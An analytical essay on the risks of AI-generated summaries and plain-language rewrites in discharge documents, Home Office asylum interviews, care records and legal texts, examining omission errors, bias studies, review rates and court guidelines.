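Doctors can overlook omissions too, as physicians mostly did in the experiment with AI-drafted messages that Fox and colleagues cite. Editing can even remove useful content. JUCM, a journal of urgent care medicine, reports on a South Korean study in which six emergency physicians wrote notes for 50 cases by hand and also edited a model's drafts. On a five-point scale, completeness averaged 4.03 for the handwritten notes and 4.34 for the raw drafts, but the drafts' average fell to 4.23 after editing. The physicians may have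 cut details that they considered unnecessary but the raters did not.

Thorough checking also uses up the time a draft is supposed to save. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* reports a small randomized trial with eye doctors in Kyoto and simulated patient records. Those who edited AI drafts finished a discharge summary about a minute sooner than those who wrote from scratch, but the 95% confidence interval ran from two and a half minutes faster to half a minute slower. Hospitals may save much time only if their doctors check the drafts less carefully.

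The paediatric trial mainly tested whether families understood more, and they didn't. The difference in understanding at follow-up was −0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.10. If that scale runs from 0 to 1, as seems likely, the interval includes a gain of 7 points, like Holderried and colleagues', but not one of about 30 points, like that of Bert and colleagues' adults. Differences between the settings could explain this. Readers in the two experiments answered questions about a letter they had just been given, while the families had also talked to staff in the emergency department and answered later. The trial's comparison documents came from templates and may already have been easier to follow than an ordinary hospital letter.

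### Errors, potential harm and actual harm

A mistake in a draft injures someone only if it survives review, a reader acts on it, and nothing else prevents the consequences. A pharmacist may still ask a kidney patient about painkillers. The probability of harm from one draft is roughly

$$P(\text{error}) \times P(\text{missed in review} \mid \text{error}) \times P(\text{acted on} \mid \text{missed}) \times P(\text{injury} \mid \text{acted on}).$$

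Researchers have measured the first factor many times, in both rewritten letters and clinical drafts, but the second in only a few small studies. The evidence on the rest is mostly clinicians' opinions about what could happen.

| Study | Clinicians' ratings of potential harm | Did the AI text play a part in real care? |
|---|---|---|
| Zaretsky and colleagues | Safety concern in 18 of 100 reviews | No |
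| Rust and colleagues | 17 of 120 ratings did not agree that the text was harmless | No |
| Kornblith | Average of 0.57 out of 7 per error; three errors at 4 or higher | No |
| Yesil, on London | 26.2% of AI and 45.1% of clinicians' summaries at 3 or higher | No |
| Yesil, on the paediatric trial | No seriously consequential discrepancy in 117 final records | Yes |

These ratings are too different to combine. Zaretsky and colleagues asked about safety only when a reviewer had already reported an inaccuracy, so a dangerous omission that the reviewer overlooked couldn't count. The low San Francisco average (0.57) is taken over errors, so ten extra trivial mistakes in a summary would reduce it and make the summaries look safer. The three errors that scored 4 ("potential for permanent harm") or more are a better guide to the danger. Asgari and colleagues' scheme avoids this problem by grading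 likelihood and consequence separately.

The paediatric trial put AI text into real records and found no serious discrepancies. That is good news, but only 58 of the 117 records began as AI drafts. If the true rate of serious discrepancies were 5%, a sample of 58 would contain none about one time in twenty. A hospital with 10,000 such discharges a year could therefore have several hundred serious discrepancies despite this result. Raters also judged the records rather than the children's health, and the trial didn't follow long-term outcomes.

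None of these studies measured actual harm to patients, so they can't show whether AI-written discharge documents have injured people. They also can't show whether such documents prevent injuries that the usual ones cause, which is a real possibility given how the London clinicians' summaries scored. Ordinary discharge is far from safe, and Holderried and colleagues cite an estimate that 49% of patients experience at least one medical error afterwards. The models named in these studies are all from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations, and current ones probably make fewer mistakes. The finding about wrongly expanded abbreviations may stay relevant for longer because it concerns the doctors' attention, which could well decline as mistakes become rarer.

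Measuring harm directly would take a much larger study. Suppose faulty discharge documents harm 1% of patients when doctors write them and 1.5% when a model does. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 7,700 patients in each group. A hospital the size of the one in Groningen, which discharged 1,065 patients in the week that Mehri and colleagues studied, would have enough patients for both groups within four months. Most of the work would be finding out which patients were harmed and whether something in the document, or missing from it, caused the harm.

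## Case-file summaries for officials: asylum interviews and care records

An official who decides whether someone may stay in the country, or how much help they get at home, may know that person mainly through a file, whereas a doctor who checks a drafted discharge summary has usually met the patient. If a summary of the file leaves out a fact, the official may never learn it, and the person often doesn't know that a summary exists.

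The best-documented example is the Asylum Case Summarisation tool, which belongs to the Home Office, the British interior ministry. Asylum seekers describe in an interview what they fled, and the transcript can run to more than 50 pages. A language model condenses it for the caseworker who decides the claim. Suppose a transcript includes these invented answers:

> Answer 14: The police held me for two days after the march.
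>
> Answer 61: I left through the main airport on my own passport.
>
> Answer 118: In March officers came to my mother's house and asked for me by name.

A summary might read: "Police detained the claimant for two days after a march. He later left the country by air on his own passport." The transcript supports both sentences, but the summary omits answer 118, and without it the police seem to have lost interest in him. The claim depends on whether he would be in danger if he returned.

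### What the pilots could detect

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week pilots of the tool in 2024. Caseworkers who had the summaries logged 334 cases, and a comparison group without them logged 95. According to the caseworkers' own logs, the first group spent 23 minutes (32%) less on each transcript, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72.

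Technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker could use it. They removed 9% because the summaries were inaccurate or lacked information.

Only 42% of the users who answered the survey after the first pilot (11 of 26) said that the summaries gave them the right amount of information. If all 60 users in that pilot had replied, the share could have been anywhere from 18% to 75%. The survey after the second pilot drew six replies, which the Home Office left out of its analysis. The 42% figure also doesn't show whether the dissatisfied users wanted more detail or less.

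The summaries didn't show where in the transcript each fact came from, and in follow-up interviews some users said they saved little time as a result. The designers had left out references to keep the pilot technically simple. References would let a caseworker check a doubtful sentence in seconds, but they wouldn't reveal an answer missing from the summary.

The most important finding for asylum seekers was that the tool seemed to have no effect on the quality of decisions. Assessors reviewed a sample of decisions from both groups, and a similar proportion met the required standard in each. This is weak evidence, partly because the Home Office didn't report how many decisions they reviewed. Even a review of every logged case, 334 in one group and 95 in the other, would have reliably detected only a large effect. AIDA's *Regular procedure*, part of a database on European asylum systems, reports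 that only 52% of asylum decisions met the Home Office's standards in 2024. Starting from that rate, groups of this size give an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 16 percentage points or larger.

A bigger problem is that the specialists had already removed the summaries they considered faulty. The pilot therefore tested a language model plus expert review of every summary. If caseworkers make good decisions with checked summaries, that is only weak evidence of how well they would decide with unchecked ones.

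The Home Office's own wording also became stronger within the document. It wrote in the opening summary that the tools "did not appear to" affect decision quality, but in the conclusion that the summarization tool "did not impact on decision quality". Peters and Chin-Yee found that chatbots made the same kind of change to scientific abstracts.

Outsiders can't easily fill in the missing details. The Home Office refused a freedom of information request for more about the pilots' evaluation, and in June 2026 the UK's information regulator ruled that it was entitled to refuse (ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026)).

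### The case that the tool is unlawful

Before the Home Office gave the tool to all its caseworkers, three barristers argued that parts of its use were likely to be unlawful. The digital rights organization Open Rights Group commissioned their advice and published it in March 2026 as *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process*. The opinion also covers a companion tool, Asylum Policy Search, which finds and summarizes official information about the countries people have fled.

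The barristers argue that both tools can leave out something crucial because they write new text instead of pointing caseworkers to existing text. *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims*, from the immigration law information service EIN, sets out what they think follows. A caseworker must consider all the relevant evidence, and one who relies on a summary may overlook some of it or base the decision on a mistake of fact. The Home Office may also have had a duty to investigate the tools' accuracy and bias before using them, and to consider whether it could save as much time without AI.

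The barristers also argue that fairness requires the Home Office to tell asylum seekers about the tools and show them the summaries. Inaccurate summaries could breach data protection law too, since the people they describe have no chance to correct them.

A legal opinion is advice, not a court ruling, and Open Rights Group campaigns against these tools. The argument about overlooked evidence holds only if caseworkers sometimes rely on the summary instead of the transcript, which the Home Office denies. The argument about fairness depends only on the weaker assumption that a summary could influence a decision.

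Showing claimants the summary would be fairer, and it could also help catch omissions. Model judges are poor at spotting missing facts, but the man in the example knows that officers came to his mother's house and would probably notice at once that the summary left this out. Illingworth (2026) points out in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that claimants may correct the record of their interview but may not see the summary of it.

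If asylum applicants were shown the summary, many would need a translation and time to reply, which could easily take longer than the 23 minutes saved. That delay affects whether the tool is worth having, but it doesn't make a summary the applicant hasn't seen any more reliable.

### Checks since the rollout

The tool went into general use on 27 April 2026. Open Rights Group then tried to find out how well it was working, mainly through parliamentary questions, two letters from ministers and freedom of information requests. It published its findings in October in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. According to the group, the tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, an old model by late 2026.

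Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July. Illingworth takes the counts from the department's reply to an information request. They match the percentages in the Open Rights Group report, as quoted in EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*.

| Result | Summaries | Share of the 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the initial review | 139 | 68% |
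| Failed the initial review | 45 | 22% |
| Neither passed nor failed | 19 | 9% |
| Failed a second review | 30 of the 56 reviewed again | 15% |

Summaries went to a second review if they failed or a reviewer flagged them. The second review received 11 more summaries than had failed, so some of the unexplained 19 were probably flagged. If the second review is final, the best estimate of the failure rate is 15%, and the count of 45 failures is too high. If the specialists picked summaries at random, the 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 20%.

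These rates are higher than the 9% in the pilot, significantly so according to Open Rights Group, but the specialists in the pilot applied a different test. They removed summaries that were inaccurate or had missing information. Since the rollout, a summary fails if specialists consider it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it 2 or less for factual consistency. Relevance, one of the five criteria on their form, covers whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview, but Illingworth noticed that a low relevance score can't make a summary fail.

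The summary without answer 118 could therefore pass. It is consistent with the transcript and gives a caseworker a rough idea of the case. Under the form, a summary fails for a low support rate but not directly for low coverage. A summary that omitted nearly everything would presumably fail too, because it wouldn't orient a caseworker. But the failure rate can't show how often the tool leaves out one decisive answer. The Home Office has the relevance scores, and if it published them, outsiders would learn more than they can from the pass rate.

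The prompt would also be useful to outsiders, since its wording affects what a model omits, but the Home Office has refused to let them see it. They therefore can't tell whether it includes an instruction to be brief or lists the kinds of fact a caseworker needs.

Open Rights Group's best-known figure, that specialists checked just 0.3% of the summaries, is an estimate. The Home Office hasn't disclosed how many summaries the tool wrote, so the calculation divides the 203 checked by the roughly 70,000 asylum cases the department handled in four months. Some of those cases may have had no summary, in which case the true share is higher.

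The small share has little effect on how precisely the failure rate can be estimated, because a random sample of 203 gives about the same precision whether it comes from 7,000 summaries or 70,000. But it does mean that nearly every faulty summary reaches a caseworker without a specialist having read it, whereas in the pilot none did.

Open Rights Group also doubts that the tool saves time. Monthly initial decisions since April were about 42% lower than a year earlier, and the average wait between interview and decision was 29% longer. These figures can't show whether the tool saves time, because staffing and the mix of cases also affect them. The number of people waiting for an initial decision had also halved in the year to June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

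Bot Mutiny, which summarizes reporting by the magazine WIRED, adds that the borders inspector has asked Open Rights Group for information while choosing what to inspect next year. The Home Office has promised to publish updated evaluations but plans no independent audit, saying the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration".

### Whether a human reader is a sufficient check

The Home Office's main response is that the tool doesn't decide anything. Norris (2026) states in *Asylum*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, that caseworkers must read all the evidence specific to a claimant before they decide. Quality assurers regularly check interviews and decisions, including whether the caseworker considered every document. On this view, a summary that omits answer 118 does no harm, because the caseworker will find the answer in the transcript.

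A summary may help a caseworker follow a long transcript by outlining the case first. Decisions made without summaries are also often flawed. A tired person can overlook answer 118 in the transcript itself, and according to AIDA, the UK's public spending watchdog found "significant or fail errors" in 42% of decisions sampled in the year to May 2025, before the rollout.

But the rule is about reading the evidence, not checking the summary. Alsherif and Deen (2026) note in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that caseworkers don't have to check the tool's output against the original. A caseworker could read the whole transcript, find nothing that contradicts the summary, and still give too little weight to an answer that the summary treated as unimportant.

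The reported saving is also hard to reconcile with the rule. Illingworth points out that the 23 minutes saved come from time spent reviewing transcripts, and argues that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. That is a little too strong, since people can read faster when they know what to expect, and some users described the summary as a refresher. But with a 50-page transcript, faster reading alone probably wouldn't cut the time from 72 minutes to 49. The Home Office could find out how much of the transcript caseworkers still read by recording which pages they open and for how long.

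#### A summary can change what people remember

A caseworker who has read the whole file must still remember it when writing the decision. Sim, Eiger and Kohno tested whether a misleading summary can alter people's memory of something they have seen themselves (*AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, 2026). SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) gives the details.

Participants watched a 25-second animation of a car hitting a pedestrian at a junction. The junction had a stop sign in one version and a yield sign in the other. One or two days later, participants read a summary of the video and answered 12 two-choice questions about it. The summary named the correct sign for some participants and the wrong one for others.

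Among the 328 people in the analysis, 83.6% of those who read an accurate summary chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading one, which is slightly worse than guessing. A gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. Almost all participants (96.6%) correctly remembered whether the scene took place by day or by night, so they hadn't forgotten the video altogether.

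Part of the 39-point gap comes from the accurate summary, which had just reminded its readers of the sign. Some of them probably did better than they would have with no summary. The effect also occurs without AI. In a similar experiment from 1978, psychologists showed people slides of an accident, then gave them misleading information about a road sign, and got much the same result.

How far this applies to asylum decisions depends on how caseworkers use the summary. The participants couldn't watch the video again, but a caseworker can go back to the transcript. If caseworkers read the summary first and then the transcript, the experiment is weak evidence about them. It applies better to a caseworker who read the transcript or conducted the interview some time ago, and who uses the summary as a reminder before writing the decision. The Home Office designed the tool partly for that purpose.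 In the 1978 experiment, misleading information reduced accuracy more when participants received it just before the memory test than when they received it straight after the slides, so the last thing a caseworker reads before deciding may matter most.

The experiment also tested only a changed detail. The researchers edited AI-written summaries to put in the wrong sign, and did not measure whether leaving the sign out would have made people forget it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an official's memory is no safeguard against distortions, such as a wrong arrest date in a summary, but it is only suggestive about answer 118.

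Sim and colleagues did find omissions when they had ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite describe the two clips. Nineteen of the 20 summaries didn't mention that the car hit the pedestrian. The prompt asked for at least 300 words, so a tight length limit can't be the reason. The models may have misread the animation. Summarizing a transcript doesn't require a model to interpret moving images, so these rates shouldn't be applied to the asylum tool.

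#### What caseworkers notice and report

In the pilot, the Home Office looked for over-reliance on the tool by interviewing users, 11 of them after the second phase. None thought the summary had influenced their decisions, but people are poor judges of such influence. *First Impressions* (2026) compared AI summaries with user reviews and asked participants which source had mattered more to them. The summary was the more influential source about twice as often as participants said it was, and it often swayed people who had marked it as unhelpful. Choosing between options with the help of reviews is a much lighter task than deciding an asylum claim, but caseworkers have no obvious way to notice an influence that others miss.

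Reports from caseworkers give a more direct indication. A dedicated inbox for complaints about bad summaries received seven in four months. Specialists who examined 203 summaries considered at least 30 unfit. At that rate, caseworkers would have come across about 150 unfit summaries in every thousand they used. As Illingworth says, voluntary channels always under-report, so caseworkers may have spotted many errors and carried on with the transcript without reporting them. But seven emails can't show whether staff catch errors, which an organization that relies on them to do so needs to know.

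Working conditions make careful checking harder. *An inspection of asylum casework* (2026), by the borders inspector ICIBI, records that asylum interviews and decisions had missed their quality targets for more than two years by the time inspectors examined them in 2025. Inspectors blamed compressed training and a management focus on productivity, among other causes. EIN reports that 42.2% of caseworkers were leaving each year, typically after about 11 months. A new caseworker with a target to meet has good reason to trust a clear summary and too little experience to notice what it leaves out.

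None of this proves that the tool has led to a wrong refusal, but it does undermine the claim that a human reader is a sufficient check, because nobody has measured how well these readers check the summaries. Researchers could measure this without affecting pending claims by asking caseworkers to decide closed cases with the full transcript available. Some cases would come with a sound summary and others with one that omitted a decisive answer, and researchers would count how many decisions took that answer into account. As in the paediatric discharge trial, the result could well depend on the kind of error.

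### Care records and a bias that no single file reveals

Even a caseworker who compared every summary with its source could miss an error that shows only as a pattern across many summaries. In England, local councils arrange care for many older people, and social workers record each person's health and circumstances in case notes. The amount of care depends on how serious the person's needs appear. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, a 2025 paper by Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics, tested whether language models summarize these notes differently for men and women.

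Rickman took the records of 617 older people from one London council and made a copy of each with the person's gender swapped but the same illnesses and difficulties at home. Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both from 2024, summarized both versions, as did two 2019 models, BART and T5, for comparison. This produced 29,616 pairs of summaries. Rickman then compared the men's and women's summaries by sentiment (how positive or negative the wording was), how often particular words appeared, and theme.

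Llama 3 showed no gender differences on any of these measures. The 2019 models showed some, and Gemma showed the most. Gemma's summaries discussed men's physical and mental health problems more, and more directly, and more often played down women's needs. One summary described a man with a complex medical history, poor mobility and no care package. When the gender in the same record was changed, the summary described a woman who was independent despite her limitations and able to look after herself.

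The design rules out the most obvious innocent explanation, that the women in the sample were healthier. The contrast between Gemma and Llama 3 also shows that shortening a file doesn't inevitably introduce such a bias. Both models were given the same task and notes, so the difference must lie in the models themselves, though the experiment can't show which part of their training produced it.

Rickman measured the wording of summaries, not decisions about care, so we don't know whether a social worker would have given the woman less care. Sentiment is also an imperfect measure of need, because a summary can sound negative and still leave out the fact that matters most. The models tested are more than two years old, so the results don't show how models now in use behave.

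This kind of omission is hard to catch because each summary can be defensible by itself. The notes may well have supported the statement that the woman could look after herself. Every summary leaves something out, and a social worker who compared this one with the file might think the emphasis a little optimistic but reasonable. The problem appears only when the summary is compared with the man's version, and real files don't come with a second version in which only the gender is changed.

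Even a twin would prove little, because a model can summarize the same text differently from one run to the next. It takes many files to separate bias from this random variation. Suppose that, where poor mobility matters, it appears in 80% of a model's summaries for men but 70% of those for women. A council would need to check about 290 such summaries for each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The 203 summaries the Home Office checked would be too few to reliably detect a gap of this size, even if half had been about women.

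Swapping makes the test more efficient, because each file serves as its own comparison. Suppose the model mentioned the problem only in the man's version for 12% of files and only in the woman's version for 2%. The gap would again be 10 points, but about 110 pairs would be enough to detect it. Swapping also avoids having to work out how much of any difference came from the people themselves, which a council would have to do if it compared real summaries of men and women.

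The asylum pilot couldn't have found such a pattern. The Home Office compared the two groups' outcomes for the most common nationality and saw no significant difference, but acknowledged that the numbers were too small to test every characteristic. It could run a swapping test on old transcripts without affecting anyone's claim. The test would work best with details that shouldn't affect the claim, such as whether an interpreter's English is fluent or clumsy. Changing a claimant's nationality changes the danger they face at home, and in some claims so does changing their sex, so a good summary should change too.

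## Legal texts in plain language and summaries for judges

An asylum interview is evidence, so a summary can reword it freely as long as the facts survive. The exact words of a contract or a statute create people's rights, and a rewrite that swaps one ordinary word for another can change what somebody is owed. Consider this invented clause from a home insurance policy:

> We shall pay for Valuables stolen from the Dwelling, up to $2,000 per claim, unless the Dwelling was Unoccupied. We may pay for temporary locks.

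Elsewhere, the policy defines "Unoccupied" to mean that nobody had slept in the Dwelling for the past 30 nights. A friendly rewrite might be:

> If someone steals valuables from your home, we'll pay for them, unless nobody was home. We'll also pay for temporary locks.

This reads well, but it gets three things wrong.

| Policy | Rewrite | What the customer may wrongly believe |
|---|---|---|
| Pays up to $2,000 per claim | Gives no limit | The insurer will pay $6,000 for a stolen $6,000 ring |
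| Excludes a home where nobody had slept for 30 nights | Excludes a home where nobody was in | A family burgled while out at dinner has no claim |
| "May" pay for locks | "Will" pay for locks | The insurer has to pay for the locks |

The first error, losing the limit, is an omission. The second gives a defined term its everyday meaning, which could cost the family $2,000 that the insurer owes them. The third uses the chatty "we'll" for both "shall", which creates a duty, and "may", which leaves the insurer a choice.

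Lawyers also repeat a word where a good stylist would vary it. If a policy says "home" in one sentence and "house" in the next, someone can argue that the words mean different things and that only one includes the garage.

A plain version can avoid all three errors: "If someone steals valuables from your home, we'll pay up to $2,000 per claim. We won't pay if nobody had slept there for the past 30 nights. We can choose whether to pay for temporary locks." A lawyer might still hesitate to call this equivalent, because the policy may define "Dwelling" to exclude a detached garage, and then "your home" would be too broad. A reader can't tell from the clause alone whether it does.

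### How law students rated simplified insurance sentences

Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues (2025) encountered this hesitation in *JUDGEBERT* when they asked five law students to rate simplified insurance texts. They took 297 passages of one to five sentences from Quebec's car and home insurance forms, all of which scored as hard to read on a French version of the Flesch formula. They then had GPT-4 Turbo simplify each passage, instructing it to keep the meaning the same.

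The researchers wanted to measure legal meaning, which they define as how well a text conveys the legal details and exceptions without misrepresenting the law. Omissions therefore count against a text. They distinguish legal meaning from ordinary meaning. In everyday speech, "automobile" and "vehicle" mean nearly the same thing, but under Quebec's road safety code a vehicle can also be human-powered, so a bicycle is a vehicle but not an automobile.

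The students first decided what kind of provision they were reading, such as an exclusion or a definition. They then formed an overall impression of the simplification, which set its starting score: 10 if it seemed accurate, 6 if it seemed imprecise and 1 if it was plainly wrong. Finally, they took off a point for each error, down to a minimum of 1. They looked for four types of error:

- a hallucination, such as cover for a risk that the clause doesn't mention
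- an omission, such as a missing maximum amount
- an inconsistency, where the simplification alternates between two words for one legal term
- a confusion, where the simplification contradicts the source, for example on how soon the customer must report a claim.

On this scale, the first impression can matter more than the errors. The friendly rewrite of the burglary clause contains one omission (the limit) and two confusions. A student who initially found it accurate would give it a 7, still in the "accurate" range, while one who initially found it imprecise would give it a 3. If the missing limit were the only error, the first student would give the rewrite 9 out of 10, even though that error could leave a customer $4,000 short.

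Even a 10 on the scale means only that the legal meaning "tends to be preserved". Beauchemin and colleagues defined it this way because most of the students were reluctant to call two texts equivalent, and because they themselves saw a legal risk in calling any simplification perfect. The students had good reason to be cautious, because they saw each passage without the rest of the contract.

GPT-4 Turbo didn't have the rest either, and this seems to have mattered in at least one of its rewrites. The original sentence cancelled part of an exclusion "under the following conditions", which GPT-4 Turbo changed to "under certain conditions". Readers of the simplified sentence learn that there are conditions, but not that they come next in the text.

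The students often disagreed. Their agreement on legal meaning was only 0.10 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for more than two raters, compared with 0.55 on the type of provision. Three of them gave many perfect scores, and the other two were much more likely to give a 1. Beauchemin and colleagues think this fairly reflects how open legal texts are to interpretation, and they used the average as the final score. But if three students give a passage 10 and two give it 1, the average is 6.4, which is not close to any student's score. A developer would learn more from knowing that two of the five legally trained readers thought the simplification was plainly wrong.

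### Teaching a metric to score legal meaning

Ratings like these are expensive. The annotation budget was $5,000, while GPT-4 Turbo's simplifications cost less than $5. The researchers therefore trained a metric, also called JUDGEBERT, to predict the students' scores. They gave a small French language model each original passage with its simplification and trained it to output the average score. They trained on 60% of the passages, validated on 10% and tested on 30%, and repeated this with ten random splits.

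The table compares JUDGEBERT with general measures of similarity and simplification quality. The first column of figures gives the correlation with the students' scores. For the second, the researchers added easy pairs of either identical or unrelated sentences to the test. The last column shows how often a measure gave a higher score than the students did.

| Measure | Correlation | Correlation with easy pairs added | Scored above the students |
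|---|---|---|---|
| JUDGEBERT | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0% |
| BERTScore (compares words) | 0.46 | 0.94 | 82% |
| LENS (trained to rate simplifications) | 0.38 | 0.56 | 30% |
| MeaningBERT (trained to rate ordinary meaning) | 0.17 | 0.81 | 82% |
| SBERT (compares whole sentences) | 0.13 | 0.92 | 77% |
| QuestEval (asks and answers questions) | −0.05 | 0.68 | 28% |

JUDGEBERT's correlation of 0.74 is the more reliable result. A second version, also trained on easy pairs of identical or unrelated sentences, reached 0.97, but that is little evidence of how well it measures legal meaning. Adding the easy pairs to the test doubled BERTScore's correlation to 0.94, although BERTScore itself hadn't changed. These pairs lie at the two ends of the scale, so any measure that scores identical sentences higher than unrelated ones will correlate well.

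Beauchemin and colleagues also used these two kinds of pair as separate sanity checks. A sound metric should score identical sentences at least 99% and unrelated ones at most 1%. The second version of JUDGEBERT passed on every pair. The first version, trained only on the students' ratings, failed on every pair, so the metric learned to score such pairs correctly only from examples of them. No general measure correctly scored more than a handful of the unrelated pairs, which came from two Quebec statutes with similar vocabulary.

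Neither check covers the cases that matter most in law. Changing "may" to "shall" in a clause, or deleting "$2,000", leaves the text almost identical but changes its legal effect. The obvious next test would be to alter clauses in this way, one decisive word at a time, as Fox and colleagues did with clinical notes.

Scores that are too high are the dangerous errors, because they let bad simplifications through. JUDGEBERT never scored above the students, which is appealing for that reason but also odd, because a model trained to match average scores would normally score too high about as often as too low. I would want to see this result repeated before relying on it.

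The comparison also favoured JUDGEBERT, since the passages were in French and most of the other metrics use English models. MeaningBERT's result of 0.17 might mean that ordinary meaning is a poor guide to legal meaning, or just that an English model handles French badly. JUDGEBERT was trained only on Quebec insurance clauses, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have overfitted to them.

### Supreme Court decisions at a seventh-grade level

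A judgment leaves more room for rewording than a policy does, because its readers usually want to know what the court decided and why. In *Translating Legalese*, Ash, Kesari and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write simple summaries of 15 well-known US Supreme Court decisions, including *Dobbs*, which ended the constitutional right to abortion. In a survey experiment, people read either a GPT-4 summary, written at a seventh-grade level, or a summary by legal experts.

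Readers of the simple summaries answered basic factual questions about the case better. They also rated the summaries' quality higher and were more willing to share them with a friend or relative. This preference was stronger among people with less formal education. Ratings and understanding improved together, as they did with Chan and colleagues' personalized health summaries.

The experiment can't show whether the improvement came from the model or from the reading level, because both changed together. A lawyer writing for seventh-graders might have done just as well. The cases were also suited to simplification, because the researchers picked prominent decisions that mostly avoid technical areas of law.

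The summaries went through several rounds of condensing. GPT-4 could handle only about 6,000 words at a time, so the researchers generally gave it the syllabus, the court's own summary of the majority opinion, instead of the full text. GPT-4 summarized the facts in a sentence or two and then the arguments, and the result was often still more than 3,000 words long. It then turned this into a short, simple essay. A qualification could disappear at any of these stages, or already be missing from the syllabus.

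The researchers expanded the prompt for the arguments by trial and error. Summaries from a one-line version sometimes left out the facts of the case, so the researchers explicitly asked for them. They also asked for definitions of legal jargon, giving four examples, and GPT-4 defined other terms too, such as "stare decisis", the principle of following earlier decisions.

The instruction to persuade the reader to agree with the court was more questionable. The researchers included it because GPT-4 had been adding counterarguments and commentary, which don't belong in an account of the majority's reasoning. But persuasive writing may earn higher ratings, so readers may have preferred these summaries partly for their persuasiveness rather than their clarity. Ash and colleagues also criticize existing summaries for often leaving out the dissenting judges' views, yet they build their own from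 the majority's side alone, so readers may never learn that other judges rejected the reasoning.

One legal professional read all the summaries and judged them faithful to the court's arguments. But Ash and colleagues acknowledge that their simplification step gives up some precision for accessibility. It is unclear how much precision was lost, because the factual questions tested what readers learned from the summaries, not what the summaries had lost. For example, the Mississippi law in *Dobbs* banned abortion after 15 weeks except in medical emergencies or cases of severe fetal abnormality. Someone who read a summary without these exceptions could still correctly say who won and why.

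### When the reader is a judge

Members of the public seldom have to act on a slightly wrong idea of a Supreme Court ruling, but a judge may decide a case on a wrong idea of the evidence. Canadian courts have recently been writing rules for judges' use of AI. On October 20, 2026, the Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees the country's federally appointed judges, published the second edition of its guidelines. *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* (Mach, 2026) reports that the 2024 edition aimed mainly to make judges aware of the risks, while the new one encourages them to use AI in ways that fit judicial principles. An appendix gives examples of appropriate, high-risk and inappropriate uses.

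For summaries, the rule on disclosure may matter as much as the list of uses. Courts must be open about which tools they have approved and how they oversee them, but an individual judge typically doesn't have to disclose using AI, any more than using a law clerk or a spelling checker. If that covers a judge who reads an AI summary of the evidence, the parties would not normally find out about the summary or be able to check it for missing facts, even though, like asylum claimants, they are best placed to notice them.

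In March, the newspaper *La Presse* reported that a Quebec judge's decision cited invented cases, and in September Quebec's courts adopted stricter guidelines on AI use, according to Lee (2026) in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*. Judges may use AI to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written, and to find information within a specified set of sources. They may not use it to analyse facts, assess evidence or draft their reasons.

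This seems a sensible place to draw the line. A judge who asks for a clearer version of her own paragraph knows what she meant, so she is well placed to notice if "may" has become "shall". A tool that finds a passage lets her read the original words. But summarizing a witness's testimony requires judging which parts matter, so I think the summary is an analysis of the facts, even if the judge regards it as a reading aid.

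European law raises a similar question about how to classify summarization. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (Corbo, 2026) quotes a recital of the EU's AI Act that treats systems as high-risk if they help judges research and interpret facts and law. The recital exempts purely administrative uses that don't affect the outcome of a case, such as removing names from published decisions. Condensing a long file belongs in the high-risk category, even though it might look like office work, because it helps judges research and interpret the facts.

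Summaries of earlier cases are less of a worry, because the full judgments remain available. One court that answered a survey by Canadian Lawyer generally bars its law clerks from using generative AI for judicial work, but lets them use the AI-written summaries on CanLII, a Canadian database of case law and legislation, to find their way around a case. They may not cite the summaries. The Office of the Commissioner for Federal Judicial Affairs Canada advises users of one AI summary tool to compare its summaries with the full text.

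Both rules work for a clerk who goes on to read the case, but they help less when the clerk uses the summaries to decide which cases to read. If a summary leaves out the exception that makes a judgment relevant, the clerk will probably skip that judgment, and nobody will check the summary against it.

### Invented cases and missing facts

Invented citations are relatively easy to expose because anyone can look them up. In April 2026 the Superior Court of Quebec annulled an arbitration award that relied on nonexistent authorities. The Tribune's *AI's use in legal decisions poses major risks* reports that the citations in the award pointed to completely different judgments. The judge held that an arbitrator can't delegate the power to decide to anyone else, especially not to a language model.

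Smaller changes are harder to catch. *Straight Up Made Up* (2025), a column in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, warned that AI tools may change a word or a legal test. In June 2025 the columnist knew of no reported decision in which a judge had inadvertently relied on an invented case, though the news from Quebec made that out of date within a year. The columnist was less confident that reported decisions were free of the subtler errors.

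An omission would be even harder to prove. A party would have to learn that the judge had used a summary, obtain a copy, find the missing fact, and show that it could have changed the result. So a shortage of proven cases would be weak evidence that omissions do no harm.

Customers are better placed than litigants here because they can keep what a company's AI tells them. Beauchemin and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which Air Canada's chatbot misled a passenger about bereavement fares, and a tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. The chatbot gave a wrong answer rather than leaving something out, but a customer who received the friendly burglary rewrite in writing could also compare it with the policy and point to the missing $2,000 limit.

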